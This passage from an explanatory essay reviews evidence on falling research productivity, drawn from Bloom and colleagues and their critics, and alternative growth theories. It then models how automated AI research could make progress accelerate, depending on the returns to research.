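The claim that progress never stops under a constant workforce is less certain. It assumes that the same number of researchers can always find something new, which would be false if the technology had a physical limit. It also assumes that old knowledge keeps its value. In the model of Le Van and colleagues, some knowledge becomes obsolete in each period. With a constant population, the steady path then has no growth, because new ideas only replace those that become obsolete.

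Obsolescence can make progress cycle. If knowledge rises above its steady path and new ideas become much harder to find, research may not replace the knowledge that becomes obsolete. Knowledge then falls below the path, ideas become easier to find, and the next round of research pushes knowledge above the path again. Le Van and colleagues prove that such cycles can exist, but they chose the parameter values for their most irregular examples as a theoretical stress test, not to match any real economy.

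The effect of a sudden jump in research effort depends most heavily on the form of the equation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also tries an alternative in which the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers, and ideas do not get harder to find. The paper chooses the parameters so that a small increase in researchers has the same immediate effect as in the power law with λ = 0.75. A tenfold increase then raises the pace of progress only 2.7-fold, compared with 5.6-fold under the power law. A ten-million-fold increase makes progress about 13 times as fast under the alternative, while the power law gives an initial pace nearly 180,000 times as fast. The two equations give almost the same results when the number of researchers grows by a few percent, but automated research could increase effort by far more.

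## Measured research productivity in the wider economy

The low β for chips and the much higher β for the US economy come from the same set of measurements. Bloom and colleagues calculated research productivity from data on research effort and progress for the whole US economy, for chips, crops and diseases, and for more than a thousand firms.

### Turning spending into researchers

As with chips, Bloom and colleagues estimate research effort in most fields by dividing each year's spending by a skilled wage, the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. The result is the number of graduates the budget could have hired, which they call the effective number of researchers. If a field's budget rises from $10 million to $40 million while the graduate wage doubles from $50,000 to $100,000, its research effort rises from 200 to 400 effective researchers.

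Dividing research spending by a wage instead of correcting it for inflation matters because research budgets also pay for equipment. As an economy grows, a team of constant size can afford better computers and instruments each year. In models where a constant team sustains constant growth, those better tools help sustain it. Correcting for inflation would count them as extra research effort, so research productivity would seem to fall even if Romer's assumption were right. Wages rise with the economy, so dividing by them removes this effect.

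The wage adjustment also accounts for differences in talent. If a field grows by hiring less able people and pays them less, they add less to measured effort. Partly for this reason, the main calculations set λ to 1. A lower λ would shrink the measured decline but not reverse it.

### The American economy

For the economy as a whole, the measure of progress is growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the output from a given amount of labour and capital. The measure of research effort is spending, which includes investment in software, books, music and films as well as R&D. On these measures, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen 41-fold, halving about every 13 years. Slower TFP growth accounts for less than a factor of two of that fall, and the rise in effort accounts for the rest.

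*Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) also counts researchers abroad, as Jones did in 1995. The number of researchers in OECD countries rose 3.4-fold after 1981. With such counts, the decline in research productivity is about as large as without them, or larger.

Some economists had already suggested that the national figures could fit with constant research productivity if a growing economy makes more kinds of product, so that the number of researchers per product stays the same. National totals cannot rule this out, so Bloom and colleagues also measured individual products.

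### Chips, crops, medicine and firms

Each field needs its own measure of progress. For crops it is the yield per acre. For diseases it is the years of life saved, which the economists calculate from the share of deaths a disease causes, the years its victims would otherwise have lived, and the fall in its death rate. Spending by disease is hard to find, so they count scientific publications or clinical trials instead. Bloom and colleagues report these changes:

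| Case | Period | Rise in research effort | Change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | Fell 18-fold |
| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | Fell 52-fold |
| Corn, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5.3-fold | Fell 12-fold |
| Cotton, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | Rose 1.7-fold |
| Cancer, publications | 1975–2006 | 3.5-fold | Fell 1.2-fold |
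| Cancer, clinical trials | 1975–2006 | 14-fold | Fell 4.8-fold |
| Heart disease, publications | 1968–2011 | 5.1-fold | Fell 5.3-fold |
| Heart disease, clinical trials | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | Fell 25-fold |
| Firms' sales growth, three decades | 1980–2015 | 3.8-fold | Fell 9.2-fold |

The two figures for chips match because the economists assume that chip density grew by a steady 35 percent a year. Any slowdown in Moore's law would make the decline in research productivity steeper. The rise in research effort depends on which spending they count. In an earlier draft, the increase was 25-fold since 1970, according to Marginal Revolution's *A Very Depressing Paper on the Great Stagnation* (2016).

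In the 2017 version, Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity fell between 8-fold and 26-fold across the industry. The 8-fold estimate comes from weighting each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, which for Intel fell from 75 percent in 1970 to 8 percent in 2010. The estimated fall for Intel alone is 347-fold, but this mostly reflects the company's own growth, since it did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971.

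Research productivity has fallen less steadily in medicine. For cancer, it rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s before it fell. For drug development, Bloom and colleagues measure output by the number of new drugs that American regulators approve each year. They find that productivity fell 11-fold between 1970 and 2007, then partly recovered, so that in 2014 it was 5-fold lower than in 1970.

The firm data cover many more industries but measure progress crudely, by growth in sales, stock-market value, employment or sales per worker. A firm's sales growth can speed up because it enters a new market or slow down because its market is full. The main sample also leaves out decades in which a firm shrank. When Bloom and colleagues include them, counting any growth below 1 percent as 1 percent, research productivity falls 7.9-fold instead of 9.2-fold. About 12 percent of the firms in the three-decade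 sample became more productive at research.

A separate sample from the US Census includes the number of scientists and engineers at each firm, so Bloom and colleagues don't need the wage calculation. Using that count, they find that research productivity fell by 6 percent a year, compared with 7.8 percent when they use spending.

Research productivity has also fallen outside the United States, though not in every industry. According to What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, Boeing and Hünermund repeated the firm-level analysis and found a similar decline in Germany and a much steeper one in China. Miyagawa and Ishikawa found that research productivity rose in some Japanese industries and fell in others between 1996 and 2015, with no statistically significant decline overall.

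### The implied values of β

With λ set to 1, β equals the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which the technology improves. The table gives the values of β from Bloom and colleagues' 2017 calculations and from their 2019 appendix, where they assume that the graduate wage rose one percentage point a year faster. Where a crop has two values, the first counts only seed research and the second adds crop protection. The last column is 1/β, using the 2017 values.

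| Field | Years for research productivity to halve | β (2017) | β with faster wage growth (2019) | Returns to research (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Firms, four output measures | 5 to 15 | 0.9 to 1.8 | 0.8 to 1.7 | 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Cotton | 21; no fall | 2.5; −0.9 | 1.8; −1.7 | 0.4; undefined |
| US economy | 13 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Soybeans | 9; 16 | 6.3; 3.8 | 5.5; 2.9 | 0.2; 0.3 |
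| Wheat | 11; 21 | 6.8; 3.7 | 5.7; 2.6 | 0.1; 0.3 |
| Corn | 7; 11 | 7.2; 4.5 | 6.4; 3.8 | 0.1; 0.2 |

Chips have by far the lowest positive β. The β for the whole economy is about 17 times as high, and most of the crop values are even higher. Some of this spread comes from differences in units, since doubling the transistors on a chip is not comparable to doubling a nation's productivity. But when Bloom and colleagues measure the semiconductor industry by its total factor productivity, β is still only 0.3.

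Research productivity has fallen slightly faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, even though chips have the lowest β, because chips improved much faster. Chip technology grew by 35 percent a year while research productivity fell by about 7 percent a year. In the wider economy, growth was only about 1.5 percent a year and research productivity fell by about 5 percent. If chips had also improved by about 1.5 percent a year, a β of 0.2 would have lowered their research productivity by just 0.3 percent a year, and it would have taken more than two centuries to halve.

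Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand caused the difference. Better chips are useful almost everywhere, so firms kept expanding chip research even as each doubling took more of it. The fast decline in research productivity therefore reflects how far the technology advanced, and is weak evidence about how steeply difficulty rises with each step.

### What counts as one idea

The most detailed critique of these measurements is a 2021 essay by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* They first object that Bloom et al. define an idea inconsistently. For chips and crops, an idea raises the measured level by a fixed percentage, but for medicine it adds a fixed amount of life expectancy. Crop yields also grew linearly, yet Bloom et al. measured their growth in percentages.

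If progress is measured by a quantity that has grown steadily, output is always roughly constant, and measured productivity depends only on the number of researchers. A different measure can change the result. Guzey and colleagues argue that each additional year of life expectancy probably takes more ideas than the one before. Using a logarithmic measure based on that assumption, they find that medical research became 1.2 times as productive between 1975 and 2006.

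In their reply, which Guzey and colleagues published with the essay, the four economists defend measuring growth in percentages by arguing that exponential growth is what has raised living standards. They add that if a field needs exponentially more research to achieve linear growth, exponential growth in that field must be getting harder to achieve.

The choice between percentages and absolute amounts matters most for chips, where each researcher's yearly contribution rose if it is measured in transistors. For the economy as a whole, each researcher's contribution fell on both measures. Guzey and colleagues point out that American TFP has grown along a straight line since 1950, so a growing number of researchers produced about the same absolute gain each year. Contributions per researcher also fell on both measures for corn, soybeans and wheat, where β is well above 1.

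### Whose research, and how good the researchers are

Guzey and colleagues also try to show that the 18-fold figure for chips is fragile. They start with the 8-fold estimate, which leaves out research unrelated to semiconductors, and suppose that half of the remaining research went into products such as solar cells and sensors. That brings the rise down to 4-fold. If the best engineers also left for software, and the average chip researcher came to produce a quarter as many ideas, the rise would disappear. If ageing, bureaucratic companies also made research twice as hard to carry out, ideas for better chips would have become twice as easy to find.

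Only the reduction to 8-fold is based on data about chip firms, and Bloom and colleagues had already made it. Guzey and colleagues acknowledge that the rest is a thought experiment, and they think it very unlikely that the number of researchers needed to double chip density stayed constant.

The point about talent is still fair, because pay does not track ability closely. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak earned $25,000 a year as a Hewlett-Packard engineer in 1976, about 22 percent more than the average male graduate. If a field loses people like him and replaces them with less able people at similar salaries, measured effort stays the same while real effort falls. This could distort the figure for chips more than the national one, since engineers who move to software remain in the national total.

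A field's progress may also come from research done elsewhere. The blog Nintil gives the example of the chip designer AMD, which made its processors about six times as fast on a standard speed test between 2016 and 2020, although its research spending had stayed flat. Intel spent far more and made its processors 1.5 times as fast. But TSMC manufactures AMD's chips, and AMD may have learned from Intel's earlier work. Dividing AMD's progress by its own spending would therefore give a misleading measure of research productivity.

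To get around this, Nintil recalculates the rise in effort using only TSMC and the firms that supply manufacturing equipment. These companies work on fitting more transistors onto a chip and leave chip design to others. Their effective number of researchers rose 8.11-fold between 1995 and 2015, matching in 20 years the rise that the lowest industry-wide estimate shows over 43. Correcting for inflation instead of wages gives an 8.33-fold rise. Nintil initially doubted the mix of firms but concluded that the original result stands.

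Research in other fields does not by itself explain the decline in measured research productivity. If materials scientists outside the chip industry make a discovery that improves chips, the industry's measured productivity rises, because their work is not counted as its research. Bloom and colleagues point out that leaving out such research would exaggerate the decline only if it grew more slowly than the measured research.

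### Productivity statistics and missing quality gains

Guzey and colleagues regard TFP as a very poor measure of innovation. American TFP fell by about 2 percent between 1973 and 1982. Over the same years, the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose by 16 percent, and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although its income per person had doubled. Recessions, bad management and poor allocation of capital affect TFP, and it largely misses free products. Wikipedia helped replace a printed encyclopedia that people paid for, so its growth may have appeared as a loss in economic statistics.

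This criticism matters because the case studies cannot show whether new fields make up for slower progress in old ones. Only a measure of the whole economy can, and the available measure is TFP. Guzey and colleagues quote Bloom himself saying in an interview that progress in any one technology may slow while new technologies keep appearing.

Even so, mismeasured growth could overturn the result only if the error had grown enormously over time. If true growth had always been twice the official figure, research productivity would still have fallen by the same factor. For research productivity to have stayed constant, true growth would have had to rise 23-fold, as research effort did, from 1.5 percent a year in the 1930s to about 35 percent now. The internet may be worth far more than the statistics record, but hardly enough to produce that much growth every year.

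The estimate of β is more vulnerable to mismeasured growth. If true growth was 3 percent a year instead of 1.5, research productivity still fell by about 5 percent a year, but β would be about 1.7 instead of 3.4, which would double the returns to research. Such an error can therefore greatly affect a forecast that uses β, even if it doesn't change the direction of the trend in research productivity.

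Individual products raise a similar problem. Seed companies also breed corn to resist pests and drought, which can save farmers money without raising yields in an ordinary year. Chip firms work on power consumption as well as density. What's New Under the Sun calculates that, because research effort on corn rose between 6-fold and 20-fold, the share aimed at higher yields would have had to fall by 83 to 95 percent for research productivity to have stayed constant. The essay's author accepts that the share may have fallen, but not by that much.

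Such a shift could still explain part of the high β for crops. Bloom and colleagues also estimate β using the TFP of agriculture as a whole, which also counts savings on labour and materials. Assuming faster wage growth, they get 1.6 with American research spending and 2.7 with global spending, compared with 3.8 and 6.4 for corn.

### Which figures survive

Research effort grew much faster than the rate of progress in the national economy, in chips, in three of the four crops and in most firms, and none of the corrections based on data reverses this. For chips, the industry-wide estimates of 8-fold to 26-fold imply a low β, between about 0.14 and 0.22.

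The national halving time of 13 years lengthens to 16 or 17 under the other two wage measures that Bloom and colleagues tried. The national β is less certain, since it depends on both the wage measure and how much growth the statistics miss. The β values for individual crops are too unstable to apply to other fields. For example, cotton's β turns negative when research on crop protection is included.

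These measurements don't show why research productivity fell. It falls when the easiest discoveries run out, but also when firms spend more on defending their market position or when bureaucracy slows their researchers. The β values in the table attribute the whole decline to the rising level of technology. If other causes contributed, those values overstate how quickly ideas are getting harder to find.

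## Other explanations of the same data

Research effort in the American economy has risen steeply while productivity growth has not. The idea production equation accounts for this by rising difficulty, but economists have proposed other causes that fit much of the same history. These causes matter to forecasters because they imply different results if the number of researchers changes suddenly, as it could with AI.

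For comparison, in the worked example with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, the growth rate halves about 31 years after a hiring freeze begins. A tenfold jump in researchers temporarily makes growth 5.6 times as fast.

### Constant gains instead of constant growth rates

In *Should-Read*, a brief comment on the study by Bloom and colleagues, the economist Brad DeLong (2017) asked why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark for research. Choosing a different benchmark doesn't by itself change any forecast, because the idea production equation predicts the same number of transistors on a chip whether engineers measure progress by transistors added or by percentage growth.

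In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2022) makes a stronger claim that does affect forecasts. He finds that TFP rises by roughly the same amount each year, so its percentage growth rate falls as its level rises. Measured in units that set its 1947 level to 1, American TFP has risen by about 0.0245 a year. Growth was therefore about 2.5 percent a year at first and half that four decades later, when TFP had doubled.

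Philippon fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to American data from 1947 to 1983, then extended both to 2019. The straight line came much closer to what happened. He also made ten-year forecasts for 23 countries, using data from 1890 onwards. The forecasts that assumed constant percentage growth had errors 30 to 60 percent larger than those that assumed constant gains. Callum Jones, Lopez-Salido and Philippon, in *Is Growth Additive?*, reach the same conclusion for the United States with Bayesian methods. (Callum Jones is not the Charles Jones who developed semi-endogenous growth theory.)

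The size of the yearly gain occasionally changes. In the United States it rose around 1930, which Philippon links to the spread of electricity. British data show a similar break around 1830, during the industrial revolution.

When β is 1 and the number of researchers is constant, the idea production equation predicts constant gains. With that β, the growth rate in the worked example would take 75 years to halve if hiring stopped, instead of 31. But the number of researchers has grown enormously since 1947, while the yearly gain has not. Either extra researchers add almost nothing, in which case AI researchers might not add much either, or research gets harder more steeply than a β of 1 implies.

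Philippon sketches a model in which TFP is the logarithm of accumulated knowledge, so difficulty rises more steeply. If λ and the growth of research effort are the same as in the worked example, a hiring freeze halves the yearly gain in TFP in 31 years, and the growth rate falls even faster. A tenfold jump in researchers still puts technology 54 years ahead of its old path. But 54 years of constant gains would raise American TFP by less than half from its 2019 level, whereas the same lead doubles TFP in the worked example.

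This evidence therefore counts more against Romer's model, in which a fixed research staff sustains exponential growth, than against the view that ideas get harder to find. Philippon himself writes that additive growth can be expressed as a semi-endogenous model.

The additive pattern may not apply to AI software. Philippon argues that exponential growth requires discoveries that improve the tools of discovery. Drugs found with a microscope, for example, don't help anyone build a better microscope. AI systems that help design their successors do improve the tools of discovery. Philippon also thinks that chips have probably improved faster than an additive model implies, but more slowly than a fully exponential one does.

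### More products to improve

In another group of models, called Schumpeterian, research on any one product does not get harder, but a growing economy has more products to improve. Suppose 100 researchers are divided evenly among 10 products and improve each by 2 percent a year. If the population doubles, and the numbers of researchers and products double with it, each product still has 10 researchers and still improves by 2 percent a year.

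If Q is the number of products, the growth rate in these models is:

g = δ (L/Q)^λ

The technology level does not appear on the right-hand side, so β is zero for each product. If the numbers of researchers and products stopped growing, technology would keep growing at the same rate forever. With λ at 0.75, a tenfold jump in the number of researchers would make growth 5.6 times as fast permanently if the number of products stayed the same. If the number of products later rose tenfold too, growth would return to its old rate.

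Ha and Howitt (2006), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, tested this theory against the semi-endogenous one. Howitt had helped to develop the Schumpeterian models. The number of R&D scientists and engineers in five leading industrial countries grew throughout the second half of the twentieth century, but its growth rate fell by more than two-thirds. Semi-endogenous theory predicts that TFP growth should eventually fall too, yet American TFP growth showed no overall trend between 1950 and 2000. Schumpeterian theory requires R&D spending to be a steady share of output for growth to be steady, and American R&D spending stayed between 2.1 and 2.9 percent of national output from 1957 onwards.

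Ha and Howitt also estimated both models on data up to 1980, 1985, 1990 or 1995, and used each to forecast productivity up to 2000. The semi-endogenous model's average error was almost twice the other model's (8.51 against 4.35), because it predicted a slowdown while growth was picking up.

The result depends partly on the period. By one measure that Philippon uses, American TFP growth fell from around 2 percent a year in the early 1950s to 0.5 percent after 2010, so a slowdown came after Ha and Howitt's data ended. The result also depends on what counts as research. When Ha and Howitt left out space and defence R&D, most of the fall in the growth rate of American research staff disappeared, and R&D spending rose steadily as a share of output. They acknowledge that these trends would favour semi-endogenous theory, although their forecasting test still favoured the Schumpeterian model.

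*Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models* (Herzer 2020) reviews 17 tests of the two theories. Nine supported Schumpeterian models and one the standard semi-endogenous model. Three supported a hybrid in which the number of products grows more slowly than the population, and the other four supported none of these models.

Herzer argues that all 17 have serious flaws. Many use patents to measure knowledge, and some use estimates to fill gaps in the data on researchers. Others use statistical tests that can classify a rising series as stable. For example, researchers' share of American employment roughly tripled between 1950 and 1993, but a common version of one test, which allows for one year of lagged effects, classifies it as stable. When Herzer allowed for four years, the test no longer classified it as stable.

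Herzer then ran new tests on data from 1981 to 2014 for the United States and 19 other rich countries. Researchers' share of employment rose in every country, but none had a lasting increase in TFP growth. The level of TFP did have a stable long-run relationship with the number of researchers, as semi-endogenous theory predicts. *Testing R&D-Based Endogenous Growth Models* (Kruse-Andersen, 2023) also finds evidence against Schumpeterian models and for fishing out, using American data from 1953 to 2018.

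*R&D Policy and Schumpeterian Growth*, however, finds that R&D tax credits have a long-lasting effect on growth in American manufacturing, while direct subsidies have only a short-run effect. The lasting effect fits Schumpeterian theory, but it doesn't rule out semi-endogenous growth, because a temporary boost to growth can take many decades to fade when β is low.

Schumpeterian theory also has to assume that the number of products grows in exact proportion to the population. If it grows even slightly more slowly, research per product increases over time, and growth should speed up unless ideas also get harder to find.

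Research productivity has also fallen for single products, such as chips and corn, which is the strongest evidence that dilution is not the complete explanation. Dilution could still account for part of the high national β, but that part would not apply to an AI laboratory whose researchers all work on one family of models.

### Less able researchers

Research productivity can also fall because new researchers are less able than existing ones. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49 percent between 1960 and 2017. Over roughly that period, the share of the labour force working in research tripled.

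Nobody measures research ability directly, so Ekerdt and Wu infer it from pay. In a survey that follows American graduates over time, people who left research for other work earned less than the researchers who stayed. Ekerdt and Wu assume that people who switch are close to the margin between the two kinds of work, so the pay gap implies that the marginal researcher is less able than the average one. They combine this with census data on how unequal researchers' pay has become, and use a model of career choice to estimate ability in earlier decades.

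One explanation is that the expansion of college education caused most of the fall. In 1960 few people went to college, and those who did were unusually able. As more people attended, the average ability of graduates and researchers fell. A decline in the share of graduates who go into research slightly offset the fall in researchers' average ability.

Other data fit this account, though less conclusively. In two long-running American surveys, scientists and engineers in the later generation scored lower on an aptitude test than those in the earlier one, while other workers showed no such decline. Ekerdt and Wu (2026) also find that inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s had about 43 percent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. They caution that differences in experience could explain part of the gap, especially if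 the burden of knowledge has made the early years of a career less productive.

When Ekerdt and Wu correct for the decline in ability, the long-run growth rate that semi-endogenous models predict rises by a factor of 1.85. For a given growth rate of the workforce, β is therefore lower by the same factor. The same correction would reduce the national β from 2.5–3.4 to about 1.4–1.8. In the worked example, growth would then take almost 60 years to halve after a hiring freeze, instead of 31.

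Bloom and colleagues divide research budgets by graduate wages, which should already correct for some differences in ability. But if graduates in general became less able, their average wage would be lower than otherwise, so dividing by it would miss much of the decline in researchers' ability.

In a later version of *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu conclude that, once researchers' ability is taken into account, research productivity has fallen half as much as earlier studies found. They do not reject semi-endogenous growth. Their model predicts that researchers' ability will stop declining when the share of people in research stops rising, but that ideas will keep getting harder to find.

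A field that hires ten times as many researchers has to recruit less able people, whereas a developer that runs ten times as many copies of an AI system gets the same ability from each. Part of the reason human research workforces become less productive per person as they grow would therefore not apply to AI.

### Ideas that yield less growth

Research could be as productive as ever without speeding up the economy if firms gained less from new ideas or if something else held them back. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) separates these possibilities with data on American firms' research, patents and growth, using patents to count ideas.

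*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* finds that firms get more patents for each unit of research than they used to. Firms whose patenting grows faster also have faster growth in output per worker, and this relationship has stayed fairly steady over four decades. The part of firms' growth that patents do not explain has declined. An earlier 2025 version of the paper also found little evidence of a general decline in high-quality patenting.

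The study does not identify what is slowing firms down, but EIG suggests some possible causes. New methods may spread more slowly from leading firms to the rest, and slower labour force growth since the 1970s has reduced the rate at which people start companies. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell.

Defenders of semi-endogenous growth models can reply that patents measure knowledge poorly. Herzer calculates that the American stock of patents grew by 2.8 percent a year between 1980 and 2014. If knowledge had grown that fast, output per worker would have risen by 4.3 percent a year according to a standard growth model, but it rose by only 1.6 percent. The average patent may now represent a smaller advance than it used to. If so, ideas of a given size could be getting harder to find even while patents per researcher rise.

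The steady link between patents and productivity is also weaker evidence against semi-endogenous growth than it first appears. Fort and colleagues relate productivity growth to growth in patenting. If that relationship holds, a firm that produces the same number of patents every year gets no lasting growth from them. To keep growing, it needs more patents each year, and so more researchers each year unless each researcher becomes more productive.

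If Fort and colleagues are right, freezing research effort would not reduce the flow of ideas, though it would probably slow growth. Multiplying the number of researchers would produce many more ideas, but the economy would grow less than one would expect from that increase. AI capabilities could rise quickly while slow adoption held back the wider economy, because a developer can use a better training method in its next system without waiting for other firms to adopt it.

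### Wasted research effort

Companies, universities and governments may also organise research badly. Rules and incentives can push researchers towards work that adds little, and large firms may prefer protecting their market position to innovating. EIG cites a study by Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti which found that market leaders are much more likely than other firms to have political connections and much less likely to innovate.

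Waste can explain falling research productivity only if it keeps getting worse. A bureaucracy that always wastes half of its researchers' time halves their productivity but does not make it decline from year to year. To account for the whole 41-fold fall in American research productivity, today's researchers would have to waste about 98 percent of their effort, even if researchers in the 1930s wasted none.

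Some institutions have also improved. In 1960, barriers kept many talented women and black men out of suitable careers. Philippon cites Hsieh and colleagues, who estimate that better use of talent since then explains 20 to 40 percent of the growth in labour productivity. This makes it harder to blame institutions for the whole decline in research productivity, though they could still account for part of it.

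If institutions cause the decline in research productivity, it could continue during a hiring freeze even if technology stood still, because the decline would depend on the passage of time rather than on progress. Adding researchers would speed up progress, but they would waste the same share of their effort as long as they worked within the same institutions.

Researchers can also crowd into the same topics and duplicate each other's work. The duplication parameter λ is meant to measure this, but economists disagree widely about its value. Herzer's review includes one study whose estimates of λ are mostly below 0.04 and another whose estimates are above 1. If λ is 0.04, ten times as many researchers would make progress only about 10 percent faster, whereas if λ is 1, they would make it ten times as fast.

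Crowding would stop getting worse if the number of researchers stopped growing, but it could severely limit the benefit of a sudden increase. A new AI laboratory might avoid much of the bureaucracy of older institutions, but it could suffer more from crowding, since copies of the same system may tend to choose the same projects.

### Predictions for a large supply of AI researchers

The table shows what each explanation implies if many AI researchers became available at once, assuming these researchers do not improve as technology advances.

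| Explanation | Effect of the AI researchers | Implication for AI forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas get harder to find | Progress speeds up sharply, then the extra growth fades | The measured β applies if difficulty rises as steeply in AI |
| Technology rises by constant amounts | Gains are larger for a time, but add less and less in percentage terms | New limit: difficulty may rise more steeply than a constant β implies |
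| Effort is spread over more products | Growth stays higher unless the number of products rises too | National β is too high for research on a single product |
| Added researchers are less able | Copies do not lower average ability, so progress speeds up more than with the same number of extra people | β is too high, perhaps by a factor of 1.85 |
| Ideas yield less growth | Ideas multiply, but the economy speeds up less | β is too high for capabilities; new limit on economic growth |
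| Institutions waste effort | Progress speeds up more if AI laboratories avoid the waste | β is too high for well-run laboratories |
| Researchers crowd into the same topics | Progress speeds up only slightly if λ is very low | New limit: the initial speed-up may be small |

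## When AI supplies the research effort

Adding a fixed number of AI researchers speeds up progress at first, but progress then slows as ideas get harder to find. If AI systems improve AI software, however, their number also grows, because better software lets the same chips do more research. Research effort then rises with the level of technology, so progress can accelerate even though each advance is harder than the last.

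### From software to labour

Let C be the computing power available to run AI researchers, and let A be the research labour that the software gets out of each unit of it. If AI systems do all the research, then:

L = CA

Chan and colleagues roughly estimate that this workforce could be equivalent to 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. Leading AI companies employ thousands. The estimate divides the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that OpenAI has enough computing power to produce in a day, about ten trillion, by the number needed for a researcher's day of work. It puts the second number at about 500,000, based on one set of tests of models on AI research tasks. It also assumes that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's systems, and that all of this computing power goes to research.

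If better software halved the number of tokens needed for a day's work, A would double and the same chips would supply 40 million researchers instead of 20 million. Replacing L with CA in the idea production equation gives:

dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ C^λ A^(λ−β). With a constant human staff, the growth rate was proportional to A^(−β), so it always fell as the technology improved. With AI labour, the exponent is λ−β, so the growth rate rises with A if λ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller. Since r is λ/β, the growth rate rises when r exceeds 1.

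### Why the threshold is 1

The returns to research, r, are the number of times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. With a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of A also doubles the supply of AI labour. Progress therefore accelerates only if doubling cumulative effort more than doubles AI labour.

Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of A takes six months. Twice as many AI researchers then start on the next doubling. How long they take depends on how much harder it is:

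- If r is 2, β is 0.5 and the next doubling takes 1.41 times as much research. Twice as many researchers finish it in 0.71 times as long, or a little over four months.
- If r is 1, β is 1 and the next doubling takes twice as much research, so it also takes six months.
- If r is 0.7, β is 1.43 and the next doubling takes 2.7 times as much research. It takes 1.35 times as long, or about eight months.

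Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table also gives the time for ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

| λ | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.71 | 20 months |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 1 | 0.7 | 1.35 | 27 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.84 | 31 months |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 5 years |
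| 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.16 | 11 years |

With λ at 1 and r at 2, the doublings take 6 months, then 4.2, 3, 2.1 and so on. Their total never exceeds about 20 months, however many doublings there are. With λ at 0.5 and r still at 2, the total never exceeds about 38 months. In both cases, A becomes infinite in the equation at the end of that period. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this, because some limit the equation leaves out would take effect first.

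So r determines whether progress accelerates, and a lower λ makes any acceleration or slowdown more gradual.

The table uses the same first doubling in every case. In practice, λ would also affect this doubling, because it determines how much progress speeds up when AI researchers first replace people.

Chan and colleagues do a similar calculation with λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, which are averages of estimates from three areas of AI research. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 76 percent as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress is ten times as fast as at the start.

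A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, since it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. If λ were 0.5 and r stayed at about 1.4, progress would take about 44 months to become ten times as fast.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that forecasters can estimate r from past growth rates. During the years these data cover, companies increased effort mainly by hiring. The estimate therefore applies to additional AI labour only if that labour can do what the new staff did.

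### From Solomonoff to Eth and Davidson

The first mathematical model of this loop came before the growth models of Romer and Jones. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) started from the fact that the cost of computing was halving about every four years. It assumed that the rate of improvement was proportional to the number of computer scientists, so the cost would halve every two years once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. Cheaper computing would then make it possible to run more artificial scientists, who would make computing cheaper still.

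Solomonoff imagined a time when machines equal to the whole human computer science community would cost $100 million. If their owners spent $10 million a year on more of them, the artificial community would become infinite after about 11 years. Spending ten times as much would shorten this to about four and a half years. Solomonoff warned that such infinities usually mean the equations are no longer valid, but thought growth of at least a hundredfold in those 11 years was very likely.

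In the notation above, Solomonoff's model has λ = 1 and β = 0, as in the equation Romer published five years later. Ideas never get harder to find, so progress accelerates with any amount of spending. Ord notes that the roboticist Hans Moravec later built similar models in which AI labour speeds up Moore's law.

In 2017, the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones added the rising difficulty of finding ideas to the loop in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They consider an economy in which machines have replaced people in every research task. Better technology raises output, part of which pays for more machines. They show that technology becomes infinite in finite time if β is below 1, which is the same condition as r above 1 because they set λ to 1.

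The values that Bloom and colleagues measured fall on both sides of this threshold. The β of 2.5 to 3.4 for the whole American economy is far too high for the loop to accelerate, while the β of 0.2 for chips is easily low enough. Aghion and colleagues suggest that AI might escape the burden of knowledge but not fishing out, because better researchers do not increase the number of ideas available to find.

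Eth and Davidson (2025) applied the threshold to fully automated AI research with computing power held fixed, so all additional labour comes from better software. Building more hardware therefore neither delays this feedback loop nor speeds it up.

That help can make a large difference in models of the whole economy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) criticises models in which economic growth explodes even though the returns to research are only 0.32. Growth can explode in these models because higher output pays for machines that produce more goods and more ideas. The essay objects that such models assume an unlimited supply of AI researchers, and that the returns would probably fall from 0.32 towards zero as that supply grew. It also criticises growth models whose predictions change completely when a parameter moves slightly above or below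 1. The essay still predicts that AI will speed up science, and its main doubt is whether the world economy could keep growing by 30 percent a year.

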